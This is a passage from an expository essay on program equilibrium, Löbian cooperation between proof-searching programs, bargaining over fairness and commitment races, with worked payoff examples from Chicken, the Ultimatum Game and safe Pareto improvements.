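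LaVictoire was more enthusiastic in his announcement, though he too called the result "a far cry from a practical approach". He was excited that two agents could cooperate by reasoning about each other without being copies. He saw this as an example of superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's term for the idea that rational players in the same position can expect to reach the same decision. When a reader couldn't think of any real one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the reply was that the game is a simple test case, like a frictionless surface in physics.

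He hoped to find out whether "best program" can be usefully defined, and whether some other class of programs has better properties. He also hoped for a program that actually implements timeless or updateless decision theory. After that, he wanted to use probabilities instead of certainties and to study games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma, though he warned that bargaining games raise many more difficulties. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), an account of how the result came about, also calls it one of the clearer examples of theoretical progress from research on "Friendly AI", MIRI's term at the time for safe and beneficial AI.

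LaVictoire and colleagues present readable source code as a limiting case, since real agents usually have some information about each other. If cooperation declined only gradually as this information got worse, much of the optimistic argument would apply to real agents too, but the proofs don't show that the decline would be gradual. According to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, MIRI's later move from proofs to probabilistic methods such as logical inductors partly solved a problem that Löb's theorem causes for agents that need to trust their own reasoning. But the new methods no longer gave Löbian cooperation. The post proposes another way to achieve cooperation, which it describes as only a rough sketch.

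*Social Choice Theory and Logical Handshakes*, a later post from December 2023, draws broader conclusions. It considers systems that can reason accurately about each other and that rank outcomes for the group in the same way. Each system checks whether the others will do their part in the best joint plan, and if so, does its own. Otherwise it falls back on something else, such as a good Nash equilibrium. The post calls this a logical handshake and concludes that no participant has to fear being exploited. If only two of three players share a ranking, those two can still act as one player.

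This argument depends heavily on the players sharing a ranking of outcomes. If they rank outcomes by total payoff, mutual cooperation comes first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a total of 4 compared with 3 or 2 for the other outcomes. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, every outcome except the crash has a total of 4, so the players would also need the same rule for breaking ties.

Others are more cautious. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives conditional cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example of what credible commitments could achieve, but warns that the same ability to commit could let several parties lock in incompatible demands. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) responds to the related hope that such conflicts won't be a problem because superintelligent systems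 will be updateless. He doubts that updatelessness would greatly improve bargaining between them.

### Could cooperation drift away?

A reader of the 2013 announcement objected that if programs reproduce according to their payoffs, CooperateBots can build up by chance among FairBots until DefectBots arrive to exploit them. The reader expected such a population to end up consisting of DefectBots, unless it happened to reach a group of CliqueBots first.

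Some arithmetic shows when this would happen. Suppose that programs meet at random, and let c, f and d be the shares of CooperateBots, FairBots and DefectBots in the population. Their average payoffs are:

- CooperateBot: 2c + 2f
- FairBot: 2c + 2f + d
- DefectBot: 3c + f + d

DefectBots do better than FairBots exactly when c is greater than f, that is, when CooperateBots outnumber FairBots. Without any DefectBots, CooperateBots and FairBots do equally well, so CooperateBots can come to outnumber FairBots only by chance.

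But the process doesn't have to end in universal defection. As soon as DefectBots appear, FairBots do better than CooperateBots by d, because DefectBots can't exploit them. If both survive, FairBots eventually outnumber CooperateBots again, and DefectBots then start to lose ground. DefectBots can take over if FairBots have died out first, but even then a few new FairBots could spread, because they would average 1 + f while DefectBots average 1.

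The reader called an equilibrium stable if a player who makes a small change ends up strictly worse off and the other player still has no better strategy. Two CliqueBots pass this test and two FairBots fail it. But two DefectBots fail it too, because a player who sometimes submits FairBot instead loses nothing and gives the other player a reason to do the same.

The objection is weaker against the argument about racing, which concerns two players who each choose one program for one game. It does show that FairBot's equilibrium is weak. If Row submits FairBot, Column can submit CooperateBot instead without lowering its payoff, and would have a reason to do so if searching for proofs took a lot of computation. If Row expected this, it would do better with DefectBot or PrudentBot, but it would still have no reason to hurry. DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot whichever player chose first,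 and if Row announced DefectBot early, Column would have a good reason not to submit CooperateBot.

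## Games with more than one acceptable agreement

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an unusually easy game to cooperate in because the players have little doubt about which outcome to aim for. Mutual cooperation treats them alike, and it is the only outcome in the payoff table that both prefer to mutual defection. A programmer can therefore write a FairBot to look for a proof of cooperation without knowing what the other programmer wants. Unequal deals are also possible, such as Row always cooperating while Column cooperates three times in four, but only programs that randomise can reach them. In Chicken, both drivers prefer every other outcome to the crash, but they rank those other outcomes differently. Programs that search for proofs can enforce several different agreements in such a game, but the proofs don't determine which agreement the players reach.

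### Chicken between programs that search for proofs

The earlier programs can play Chicken with the same rules if swerving counts as cooperating and going straight as defecting. FairBot swerves if and only if it proves that its opponent swerves, and DefectBot always goes straight. As before, each driver gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3.

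Two FairBots both swerve. The proof that they cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma uses Löb's theorem and doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it applies here too. The pair is also a program equilibrium, because a program that replaces one of them gets 2 if the remaining FairBot swerves and at most 1 if that FairBot goes straight.

Against DefectBot, however, FairBot finds no proof that its opponent swerves, so it goes straight and both drivers get 0. Refusing to cooperate with DefectBot is the worst reply in Chicken, although it was the best reply in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

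ContrarianBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will, does better here. Its rule was odd in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it is roughly how a driver should respond if the other's move is fixed. ContrarianBot finds no proof that DefectBot swerves, so it swerves and gets 1, while DefectBot gets 3. Neither owner can gain by switching programs, because 3 is the highest payoff in the game and a program that didn't swerve against DefectBot would get 0 instead of 1. DefectBot and ContrarianBot are therefore also in equilibrium, with DefectBot as the bully.

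A programmer might try to combine the advantages of both with SoftBot, a program that swerves if it proves either that its opponent swerves or that its opponent goes straight. SoftBot swerves against FairBot and against itself, by the same use of Löb's theorem, and it avoids the crash with DefectBot. But DefectBot gets 3 against SoftBot, while FairBot gets only 2, so a player who expects to face SoftBot has a reason to submit DefectBot.

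The table shows what the program on the left gets against the program at the top.

| | DefectBot | FairBot | SoftBot | ContrarianBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **FairBot** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **SoftBot** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **ContrarianBot** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

FairBot gets 3 against ContrarianBot for the same reason as against CUPOD. It can't prove that ContrarianBot's search will fail, so it can't prove that ContrarianBot will swerve, and it goes straight.

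Among these four programs, FairBot is in equilibrium with itself, and DefectBot is in equilibrium with either SoftBot or ContrarianBot. Suppose Row prepares for the fair equilibrium and submits FairBot, while Column expects Row to yield and submits DefectBot. They crash, even though each chose a sensible program for one of the equilibria. Tennenholtz's folk theorem already implied that there would be many equilibria, since a driver can guarantee a payoff of only 1 when acting alone.

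A player loses nothing by refusing to reward a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it loses a point every time the refusal fails to deter defection. Whether FairBot is a good choice therefore depends on how many DefectBots it will meet. If a fraction d of opponents are DefectBots and the rest are FairBots, FairBot averages 2(1 − d) and SoftBot averages 2(1 − d) + d. SoftBot does better for any d above zero, so each owner has a reason to switch to SoftBot while hoping that the others keep FairBot.

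### What the 2013 workshop left open

The 2014 workshop write-up, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, doesn't work through Chicken, but its list of open problems includes games with more than one "superrational equilibrium". It acknowledges that the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining game, and that this gives no insight into how to resolve the conflict.

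In a game with many moves, a modal agent needs a separate formula for each move. The definition in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* requires that provability logic can prove that exactly one of the formulas holds, so that the agent always has a definite move. A programmer could pick some deal and write the formulas so that the agent does its part if it proves that the opponent will do its part too, and otherwise plays a Nash equilibrium of the original game. If both programmers pick the same deal, Löb's theorem implies that their agents will carry it out. The programmers still have to pick the same deal, which is a bargaining problem if they want different ones.

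With more players, even a plausible idea of the right deal may not help them reach agreement. The workshop authors give the example of three agents that lose a fixed prize unless a majority agrees on how to split it. They find it easier to imagine two agents with each other's source code cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma than three such agents agreeing on a split.

As in the nomination game where Slepnev's Freaky Fairness failed, some pair can do better whatever the split. If the first two agents share a $300 prize equally, for example, the third could offer the first $200 and keep $100. The second, left with nothing, could then offer the third $150 and keep $150, and so on. Proofs would let any two of the agents rely on each other, but they wouldn't determine which partner an agent should choose.

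Slepnev had reached a similar conclusion by 2010. He was discussing a more ambitious program, which isn't explicitly told to look for cooperation. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I make this move, I get this payoff", and picks the move with the highest payoff it finds. He remarked that if the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma became slightly unequal, such agents would face the original problem again. In a symmetric game, two copies can use the fact that they will make the same move. Without that symmetry, each has to work out what the other will choose. Proving that a program will choose some move requires proving that the program won't find a proof of a higher payoff for another move. That amounts to proving that the program's theory is consistent, which can't be done within that theory.

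He also had a more general reason for doubt. If a program could play every game well against its own copies, its results would give a single correct answer to every bargaining problem, and he thought it very unlikely that such answers existed. He regarded enforcing an agreement and finding a fair one as separate problems.

Two FairBots would still cooperate if the payoffs were unequal, for example if mutual cooperation gave Row 2.5 instead of 2, because FairBot doesn't use payoffs to decide what to do. It can do without them only because its programmer has already decided which outcome to look for.

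A simple division game shows the problem a payoff-maximising program faces. Two programs each ask for a whole number of dollars. If the requests add up to at most 10, each gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose a program asks for 5 against its own copy but makes the best reply to any opponent whose request is fixed. Against a program that always asks for 9, it asks for 1. The opponent's owner therefore gets 9 by submitting the fixed program, but only 5 by submitting a copy. A program that always asked for 5 would remove this incentive, but would get nothing against opponents that asked for 9 anyway. This is the same choice as between SoftBot and FairBot.

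### When two standards of fairness collide

An agent could refuse to yield to bullies but accept any fair deal. However, agents may disagree about what is fair. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that have committed to punishing bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other considers it bullying to demand more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

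Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but a small example shows how the two standards can conflict. Suppose Row and Column both get 0 if they fail to agree. They can agree on payoffs of (0, 10), (5, 10) or (10, 0), with Row's payoff first, or on any lottery over these outcomes and (0, 0). Column can get 10 while Row gets anything up to 5. If Row gets x, where x is between 5 and 10, Column can get at most 20 − 2x.

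The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over disagreement. If Row gets x, where x is at least 5, this product is x(20 − 2x), which is highest at x = 5. Row therefore gets 5 and Column gets 10, for a product of 50.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could have got. Each could have got at most 10, so their payoffs must be equal. Solving x = 20 − 2x gives x = 20/3, or about 6.7 each.

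If Row holds the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and Column holds the Nash standard, Row asks for 6.7 and Column for 10. These demands are incompatible, because Row can get at most 5 if Column gets 10. Each considers its own demand fair and the other's excessive. If neither lowers its demand, each gets 0, or less if they have also committed to punishing bullies.

There are serious arguments for both standards. Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: it never passes over a deal that both players would prefer, treats players in identical positions alike, doesn't depend on the units of payoff, and doesn't change its choice when other options disappear. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the last condition, and the example shows why. If Row could never get more than 5, both rules would choose (5, 10), which gives each player its maximum. Adding the deals in which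 Row gets more than 5 improves Row's opportunities but not Column's. The Nash solution still gives Row 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Row more.

The agents also can't just insist on equal payoffs. Doubling all of one agent's payoffs describes the same preferences, so whether two payoffs are equal depends on the scale used for each agent. Both solutions are unaffected by such rescaling, but they still select different agreements.

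Whether the demands conflict also depends on who holds which standard. If Row held the Nash standard and Column the Kalai–Smorodinsky one, Row would ask for 5 and Column for 6.7. These demands are compatible and leave something over, since Column could get 10 while Row gets 5. Two different standards therefore lead to conflict only if each favours the agent that holds it. Agents that choose a standard long before they meet might happen to avoid this, but an agent that already knows its position has an incentive to adopt the standard that favours it.

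### Conceding by degrees

In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to reach agreement. An agent can accept a deal that it considers unfair to itself, provided that the other agent also gets less than it would have got from the deal the first agent considers fair. The two then get part of the gain from agreement, and neither profits from having an inflated idea of its fair share.

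His example was a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Full cooperation gives each player 12 in total, and full defection 8. If an opponent insists on defecting in one round while the agent cooperates in all four, the agent would get 9 and the opponent 14. An agent that accepted would give every opponent a reason to demand the same. But it could safely accept a deal that gave it 10 and the opponent 11, because the opponent would have got 12 by agreeing to full cooperation.

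In the simplest version of this idea, each agent accepts any deal that gives the other no more than what it considers the other's fair share. In the clash between standards, Row considers 6.7 fair for Column, and Column considers 5 fair for Row. The best deal that both accept therefore gives Row 5 and Column 6.7, which is much better for both than getting nothing.

The weakness of this version is that an agent's standard of fairness affects only the other agent's payoff. If Column decided that Row deserved 4 and not 5, Row would get 4 and Column would still get 6.7. Column could therefore threaten to adopt a harsher standard without lowering its own payoff. Yudkowsky avoided this by making each further concession an agent makes slightly worse for the other agent too. If the agent's fair deal was (100, 100), for example, its next offers might be (98, 99) and (96, 98).

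Suppose Row lowers the most it will let Column have by a tenth of a point for every point that Row itself falls short of its fair share, and Column does the same to Row. The deal (x, y) they reach satisfies

x = 5 − (10 − y)/10 and y = 20/3 − (20/3 − x)/10,

which gives Row about 4.65 and Column about 6.46. If Column now claims that Row deserves only 4, Row's payoff falls to about 3.64, but Column's also falls, to about 6.36. The harsher claim has cost Column a tenth of a point.

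| What the agents do | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the Nash solution | 5 | 10 |
| Both use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Each insists on the standard that favours it | 0 | 0 |
| Each caps only the other's payoff | 5 | 6.7 |
| Each also lowers the cap by a tenth of its own shortfall | 4.6 | 6.5 |

Two programs that search for proofs can carry out a scheme of this kind. Both go through the same list of possible deals, better deals first, and each skips any deal it doesn't accept. When a program reaches an acceptable deal, it looks for a proof that the opponent will do its part, and does its own part if it finds one. The programs use a stronger theory at each step (PA+1 for the first deal, PA+2 for the second, and so on) because each must be able to prove that the earlier searches failed. They settle on the first deal that both accept. But the programs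 must use the same list in the same order, so their programmers again need something in common before they start, though much less than a full agreement.

Conceding by degrees doesn't remove the incentive to hold firm against opponents that would give in. It also wastes value whenever the standards differ. For example, when Row gets 4.65, Column could have had 10. Yudkowsky's proposal took the fair outcome as given, starting from what he called a "magical" definition of it. Two agents with very different standards might find no concession that both could accept, and would then fall back on the Nash equilibrium.

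### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Graded concessions require intermediate deals. In the Ultimatum Game, the responder can only accept or reject the proposer's offer, but can choose between the two at random. Suppose the players are dividing $10 and the responder considers an equal split fair. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer's expected payoff is then slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, the amount a fair offer would have brought.

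The same calculation works for any demand above $5. If the proposer wants to keep $D, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/D.

| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always accepts | $5 exactly | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% of the time | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% of the time | $5 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 56% of the time | $5 | $0.56 |

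A responder that rejected every unfair offer would also discourage greed, but would get nothing from a proposer that made one. By accepting occasionally, the responder gets some money without making the unfair offer profitable for the proposer.

Yudkowsky uses this rule to argue that commitment races are dangerous only among agents that react foolishly to commitments. A proposer gains nothing by committing to a demand of $6 before the responder has thought about the game, because the probability of acceptance depends on the size of the demand, not on when it was made.

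The rule also improves on FairBot in Chicken. A program that treats 2 as the fair payoff could swerve against DefectBot with a probability slightly below 2/3. DefectBot would then expect slightly less than 2, so its owner would do better with a program that swerves when it proves its opponent will swerve. The fair program would average about 0.67 against DefectBot, while FairBot gets 0 and SoftBot gets 1. If a crash gave each driver −100 instead of 0, the fair program could swerve about 99% of the time, because the 1% risk of a crash would roughly cancel DefectBot's gain over the fair payoff.

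But the rule relies on the opponent responding to it. Some opponents have already fixed their demands, perhaps because they expected everyone to yield, and against them the rule only limits the losses. In the version of Chicken with the ruinous crash, the fair program averages a payoff of about 0.02 against a DefectBot, while a program that always gives way gets 1.

Two agents can also follow the rule in good faith and still do badly. Suppose the responder believes that $6 is its fair share, and the proposer offers $5. In the responder's view, the proposer is keeping $5 when it deserves $4, so the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 4/5, and about one time in five both get nothing. The rule stops an agent from profiting by lying about what it considers fair, but it doesn't resolve honest disagreements about fairness.

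A responder that expects proposers to adapt to its behaviour might also deliberately set its fair share high, at $6 for example, so that proposers learn to offer that much. The same reasoning makes probabilistic rejection attractive, but here it supports a greedier standard. Each side hopes to shape the other's incentives, and the rule does not determine which of them should adapt.

Wei Dai doubted that the rule would extend beyond this game. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said his remarks described properties a solution should have. Kokotajlo expected agents that deserve to be called rational to handle such cases well, but wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would be rational in that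 sense.

### Making conflict cheaper

Another approach tries to reduce the harm caused by disagreement about fairness without resolving the disagreement. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements in a 2022 paper about players who let delegates play a game for them. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain in a way that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give the example of two parties that would go to war over some territory. They could instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as the war would, without the fighting.

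In formal terms, let p be the pair of programs that the players would originally have used, and let f turn each player's program into a new one. U(p) lists the two players' payoffs. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if

U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every pair p,

where the inequality applies to each player's payoff, and at least one player does strictly better for at least one pair. The comparison covers every pair of original programs, so the players don't have to know which strategies they would have used, or agree on which would have been fair.

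The Center on Long-Term Risk set out a research agenda on such improvements in April 2026. One of its main examples is the surrogate goal, which changes what a threat would destroy. Suppose Column can threaten to burn down Row's full warehouse. Row could adopt a policy of responding to threats against an empty shed exactly as it would have responded to threats against the warehouse. If the shed is slightly easier to burn, Column will threaten the shed instead. Row gives in just as often as before, so Column loses no bargaining power, but when Row refuses, Column burns the empty shed rather than the warehouse and its goods.

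Other attempts to reduce conflict can make an agent more conciliatory, which lets others exploit it, or more demanding, which makes conflict more likely. A surrogate goal avoids both risks because each side makes the same demands it would have made otherwise.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether players in a program game would choose such improvements for themselves. They describe two AI assistants that have to arrange a meeting for their owners. If the assistants choose different time slots, there is no meeting.

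| | Column picks slot 1 | Column picks slot 2 | Column picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row prefers slot 1 and Column prefers slot 2, but either would rather meet in slot 3 than not meet. Each player might expect the other to submit a program that demands its player's favourite slot but yields to a completely inflexible program. The best reply to such a program is a completely inflexible one. If both players reason like this, Row's program always picks slot 1, Column's always picks slot 2, and both players get 0.

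Each player has made the best choice given its beliefs, but both sets of beliefs are wrong. Game theorists call this a subjective equilibrium. Assuming a Nash equilibrium would rule out this failure, because the players would correctly anticipate each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues do not make that assumption because they want to study such mistakes.

Their remedy is a renegotiation program, which wraps the program that the player would otherwise have submitted, known as the default. It works as follows:

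1. Check whether the opponent's program is also a renegotiation program. If not, run the default against it.
2. If it is, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Look up the outcome that this program would accept in place of the default outcome, and the outcome that the opponent's program would accept.
4. If these are the same, play the corresponding move. If not, play the move that the default would have made.

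In the scheduling example, both programs might replace every failed meeting with a meeting in slot 3. Their defaults are still slots 1 and 2, so the programs detect that the meeting would fail, meet in slot 3 instead, and get 1 each.

Renegotiation is always a safe Pareto improvement if both players use the same replacements, because the programs replace an outcome only with one that is at least as good for both. A player might still not want to take part, for fear that a willingness to renegotiate would weaken its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each player prefers some renegotiation program to its default. The players must believe that an opponent that doesn't reach an agreement with a renegotiation program will treat it just as it would have treated the default. They must also prefer to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected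 payoff.

The first condition seems reasonable for opponents that have nothing to gain from punishment, but it excludes some that could matter, such as an opponent that refuses to deal with anyone willing to renegotiate in order to make failure more frightening. The programs must also be able to recognise each other as renegotiation programs from their text. The players can choose their defaults freely but need a common template, so this method brings back a little of CliqueBot's dependence on shared text. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave relaxing such assumptions to later work.

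### Which improvement should they choose?

The scheduling programs could do better than slot 3 by replacing a failed meeting with a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which would give each player an expected payoff of 2. But Row might prefer a lottery that chose slot 1 with probability 0.6, which would give Row 2.2 and Column 1.8, and Column might prefer the reverse. If the programs propose different lotteries, step 4 sends them back to the failed meeting. The players then have to bargain over which lottery to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem.

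DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution based on what they call, following the economist Matthew Rabin, the Pareto meet minimum. This is the pair of payoffs made up of the lowest payoff each player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes range from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1), which is also what the players get by meeting in slot 3.

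Under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, each player prefers a program that is willing to renegotiate at least as far as this point. A player who settles there gives the opponent no more than the opponent would have got by conceding everything. So however aggressively the opponent bargains, the player doesn't expect a worse deal from being willing to settle there. Rabin had found a similar guarantee for players who talk before a game, but only if they know each other's strategies, while this one holds even when the players' beliefs about each other are mistaken.

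The guarantee can be small. In Chicken, a driver's worst efficient outcome is swerving alone, so each driver's guarantee is 1. They could reach (1, 1) with a lottery in which both swerve or both crash with equal probability, though they would prefer a safer option with payoffs at least as high. In the example where the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards clash, the efficient outcomes run from (5, 10) to (10, 0). Row's guarantee is 5 and Column's is 0, so Column might gain nothing over failing to agree.

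Renegotiation cannot always secure more than the Pareto meet minimum, so players can still dispute any gains above it. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in games where the players' interests partly conflict, there are always beliefs under which rational players fail to improve on this minimum, even if their programs can renegotiate repeatedly.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which the remaining dispute is large. Two AI systems are negotiating over which values to give a successor, and one demands 50% of the influence while the other demands 80%. If they fail to agree, both will try to seize control, and by default one of them will also trigger a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, they could agree not to use the device. They would still make incompatible demands and fight for control, but the fight would do less damage.

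### Cheaper conflict and bolder demands

Safe Pareto improvements hold the original strategies fixed, but players may choose different strategies if they expect an improvement to protect them. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this with moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

In Chicken, this can leave both drivers worse off. Suppose both know that programs will replace any crash with an outcome worth 1 to each. If they kept playing the equilibrium in which each goes straight half the time, they would both go straight a quarter of the time, and their average payoff would rise from 1.5 to 1.75. But going straight now gives a driver 3 if the other swerves and 1 if the other goes straight, while swerving gives 2 and 1, so going straight is never worse than swerving. If both therefore go straight, each gets 1, less than the 1.5 they averaged before the programs replaced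 the crash.

An agent might therefore refuse to take part unless the other agent's demands stay the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes two precise versions of this condition. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires that the agent's demands don't depend on whether it expected its counterpart to take part. A program can satisfy the first condition by ignoring the counterpart's willingness to renegotiate when it sets its demand, but its owner may still have chosen a higher demand because they expected renegotiation to be available. The agenda leaves open whether agents would need the second condition as well.

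Oesterheld also points out that even if an improvement makes everyone better off than some default way of playing, this doesn't show that rational agents would choose it, since they might prefer a third strategy to both. Under their assumptions about beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues partly avoid this problem by allowing any original program instead of assuming a particular default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld extended the approach in 2026 with token games, in which the agents play a substitute game and use a rule agreed in advance to translate its result into an outcome of the real one, much as two armies might agree to abide by the result of a simulated battle.

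These methods apply more widely than a bargaining solution that both sides would have to accept, because they do not require the agents to share a standard of fairness. They avoid that requirement by leaving the agents' demands unchanged. In Kokotajlo's example, renegotiation could replace all-out war with a peaceful failure to agree, but Row would still want 6.7 and Column would still want 10. A player that could make the other settle for less would still gain by doing so.

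## Who fixes or reveals a program first

In the program game, the players submit their programs simultaneously. If Row can instead fix its program and show it to Column before Column chooses, Row can gain even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Row's program cooperates with probability 0.51 if it proves that Column's program will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Column averages 1.02 by submitting a program that provably cooperates, and gets at most 1 by submitting anything else. If Column cares only about its own payoff, it cooperates, and Row averages 2.49, compared with the 2 that each player would get if both submitted FairBot.

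To do this, Row needs a program that randomises. With definite moves, Row can get more than 2 only if Column gets 0, and Column can always get at least 1 by defecting. The plan also fails if Column has already fixed an ordinary FairBot, which can't prove that Row's program will cooperate. Both then defect and get 1. Each player would therefore like to fix its program first.

### A radio that can only transmit

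Wei Dai raised this problem in 2009, in a LessWrong discussion of Schelling's work on conflict. The discussion began with a story about two people who parachute separately into unknown mountains and have to meet to collect a prize. Each has a map and a radio but doesn't know where the other landed. One announces their position, says their radio can transmit but not receive, and waits. The other walks for two days to reach them, and later learns that the first person broke the radio on purpose.

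Schelling saw something similar in firms that hire a collection agency. The agency passes demands to debtors, but the firm no longer hears their pleas.

One reader objected that the person who says their radio is broken can't prove it, so the other person should distrust the claim. Another replied that distrust may not help, because anyone who would rather walk than never meet still has to walk if the first person stays put.

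Dai saw a parallel with programs that read each other's code. Suppose an AI system can prove to another what its source code is, and the other can't credibly deny having received the proof. The first system should rewrite itself to insist on an unfair deal in its own favour before sending the proof. If it does this first, Dai wrote, the other "has no choice but to accept".

In the division game with $10, for example, Row could prove that it will ask for $9 whatever happens, which leaves Column at most $1. If both players send such a proof at once, both get nothing.

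Dai was commenting on Slepnev's post *Freaky Fairness*, in which all players submit their programs simultaneously. Dai argued that the result depends on how the players prove to each other what their code is, which the tournament rules had settled in advance.

### Unilateral and consensual proof

Dai distinguished two ways to prove source code, and described each as a trustworthy device.

With unilateral proof, only the prover enters a text. The device passes this text to the verifier, with a 1 if it is the prover's source code and a 0 if it isn't. The verifier cannot avoid learning the prover's program.

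With consensual proof, the prover and the verifier each enter a text. The device sends both a 1 if the two texts are identical and match the prover's source code, and otherwise sends both a 0. The verifier can therefore confirm only a program it has entered itself. Row can't make Column confirm a program that demands $9, because Column can enter the text of a fair program instead, and then both receive a 0.

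Dai concluded that Freaky Fairness requires consensual proof to be possible and unilateral proof to be impossible. The second requirement is hard to meet because an agent that publishes its code where everyone can inspect it has given a unilateral proof, unless the others can avoid looking. Consensual proof also doesn't stop agents from acting on suspicion. After receiving a 0, Column may decide that Row probably demands $9 and ask for $1 anyway.

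### What each side knows about the other's knowledge

Even with consensual proof, a player can profit if the two programs end up with different beliefs. In an example from another participant in the discussion, a player plants a bug in the tournament software that slightly garbles any code sent to that player's program, then submits an honest cooperative program. The opponent's program reads the player's code correctly and cooperates. The player's program receives a garbled version of the opponent's code, classifies the opponent as a defector, and defects.

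In the ordinary program game, the rules make the code common knowledge. Each player knows both programs, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on. A proof device doesn't guarantee all these levels of knowledge. The participant pointed out that a player could arrange to be out of town when the 1 arrived.

Dai first answered that his program could ask the other whether it believed it was facing a defector. If he knew the other program's code, he would know that it couldn't lie. But the other player could also be out of town for that part of the exchange and for any later confirmation. The participant compared this to the two generals problem in computer science. Two generals must attack together but can communicate only through messengers who may never arrive, so no number of confirmations can make both certain that the other will attack.

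Dai then proposed a protocol that makes this kind of cheating unlikely. It uses a secure channel between the two programs, which either player can block at any time but neither can read or alter.

1. The first program sends a 1 or a 0, chosen at random.
2. Each program answers every message with a 1 or a 0. The number of 1s it has sent may exceed the number it has received by at most one.
3. A program that receives N 1s before a time limit treats the other as a cooperator. Otherwise, it treats the other as a defector.

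To cheat, a player has to block the channel after one program has received its Nth 1 and before the other has. The player can't read the messages, so it has to guess when to do this, and its chance of guessing correctly approaches zero as N grows. Dai thought the protocol might be good enough as a proof of concept, though probably not the most efficient. The protocol protects the exchange between two programs, but either player could still have rewritten its program before the exchange began.

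He also suggested a way to avoid proving old code at all, which he called secure joint construction. The agents build a new machine together while each monitors the work, and then hand their resources over to it. In the version he sketched under *Freaky Fairness*, each player gives a text to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct text. Each player then decides whether to let the machine make its moves.

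In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents could submit a program that cooperates if everyone has handed over control and otherwise defects. If both hand over control, each gets 2. If only Row does, the program defects on Row's behalf and Column gets at most 1, so Column has no reason not to hand over control too. Neither agent has to prove what its old code was, because that code no longer chooses its move. But they still have to agree on the program's text. Dai imagined them exchanging proposals and counter-proposals until they did, and an agent could gain in that negotiation by first committing to accept only one text.

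### Two demands for 60%

Simultaneous commitments can be worse for both sides than sequential ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify the other's commitment, so both may lock in 60% before either sees that the other has done the same.

If verification were instant, this clash could happen only if both systems committed at exactly the same moment. Otherwise, the second would see the first one's demand and could settle for 40%. Faster verification therefore makes an accidental clash less likely, but each system has as much reason as before to hurry, because the first to commit still gets the larger share.

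Each system could demand 60% unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment. This seems to solve the problem, but the Center on Long-Term Risk replies that the systems might not want to make such a conditional commitment. If one system sees that the other will drop its demand when their demands conflict, it can exploit this by demanding a lot. Each may therefore prefer a commitment that it can't revoke.

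Suppose two players are dividing a resource. If both make firm demands for 60%, the whole resource is destroyed. If one demand is firm and the other is revocable, the player with the revocable demand lowers it to 40%. If both demands are revocable, the players split the resource equally.

| | Column's demand is firm | Column's demand is revocable |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's demand is firm** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
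| **Row's demand is revocable** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is another game of Chicken, in which promising to back down corresponds to keeping the steering wheel. The promise therefore only moves the contest from the demands to the choice of whether to make them revocable.

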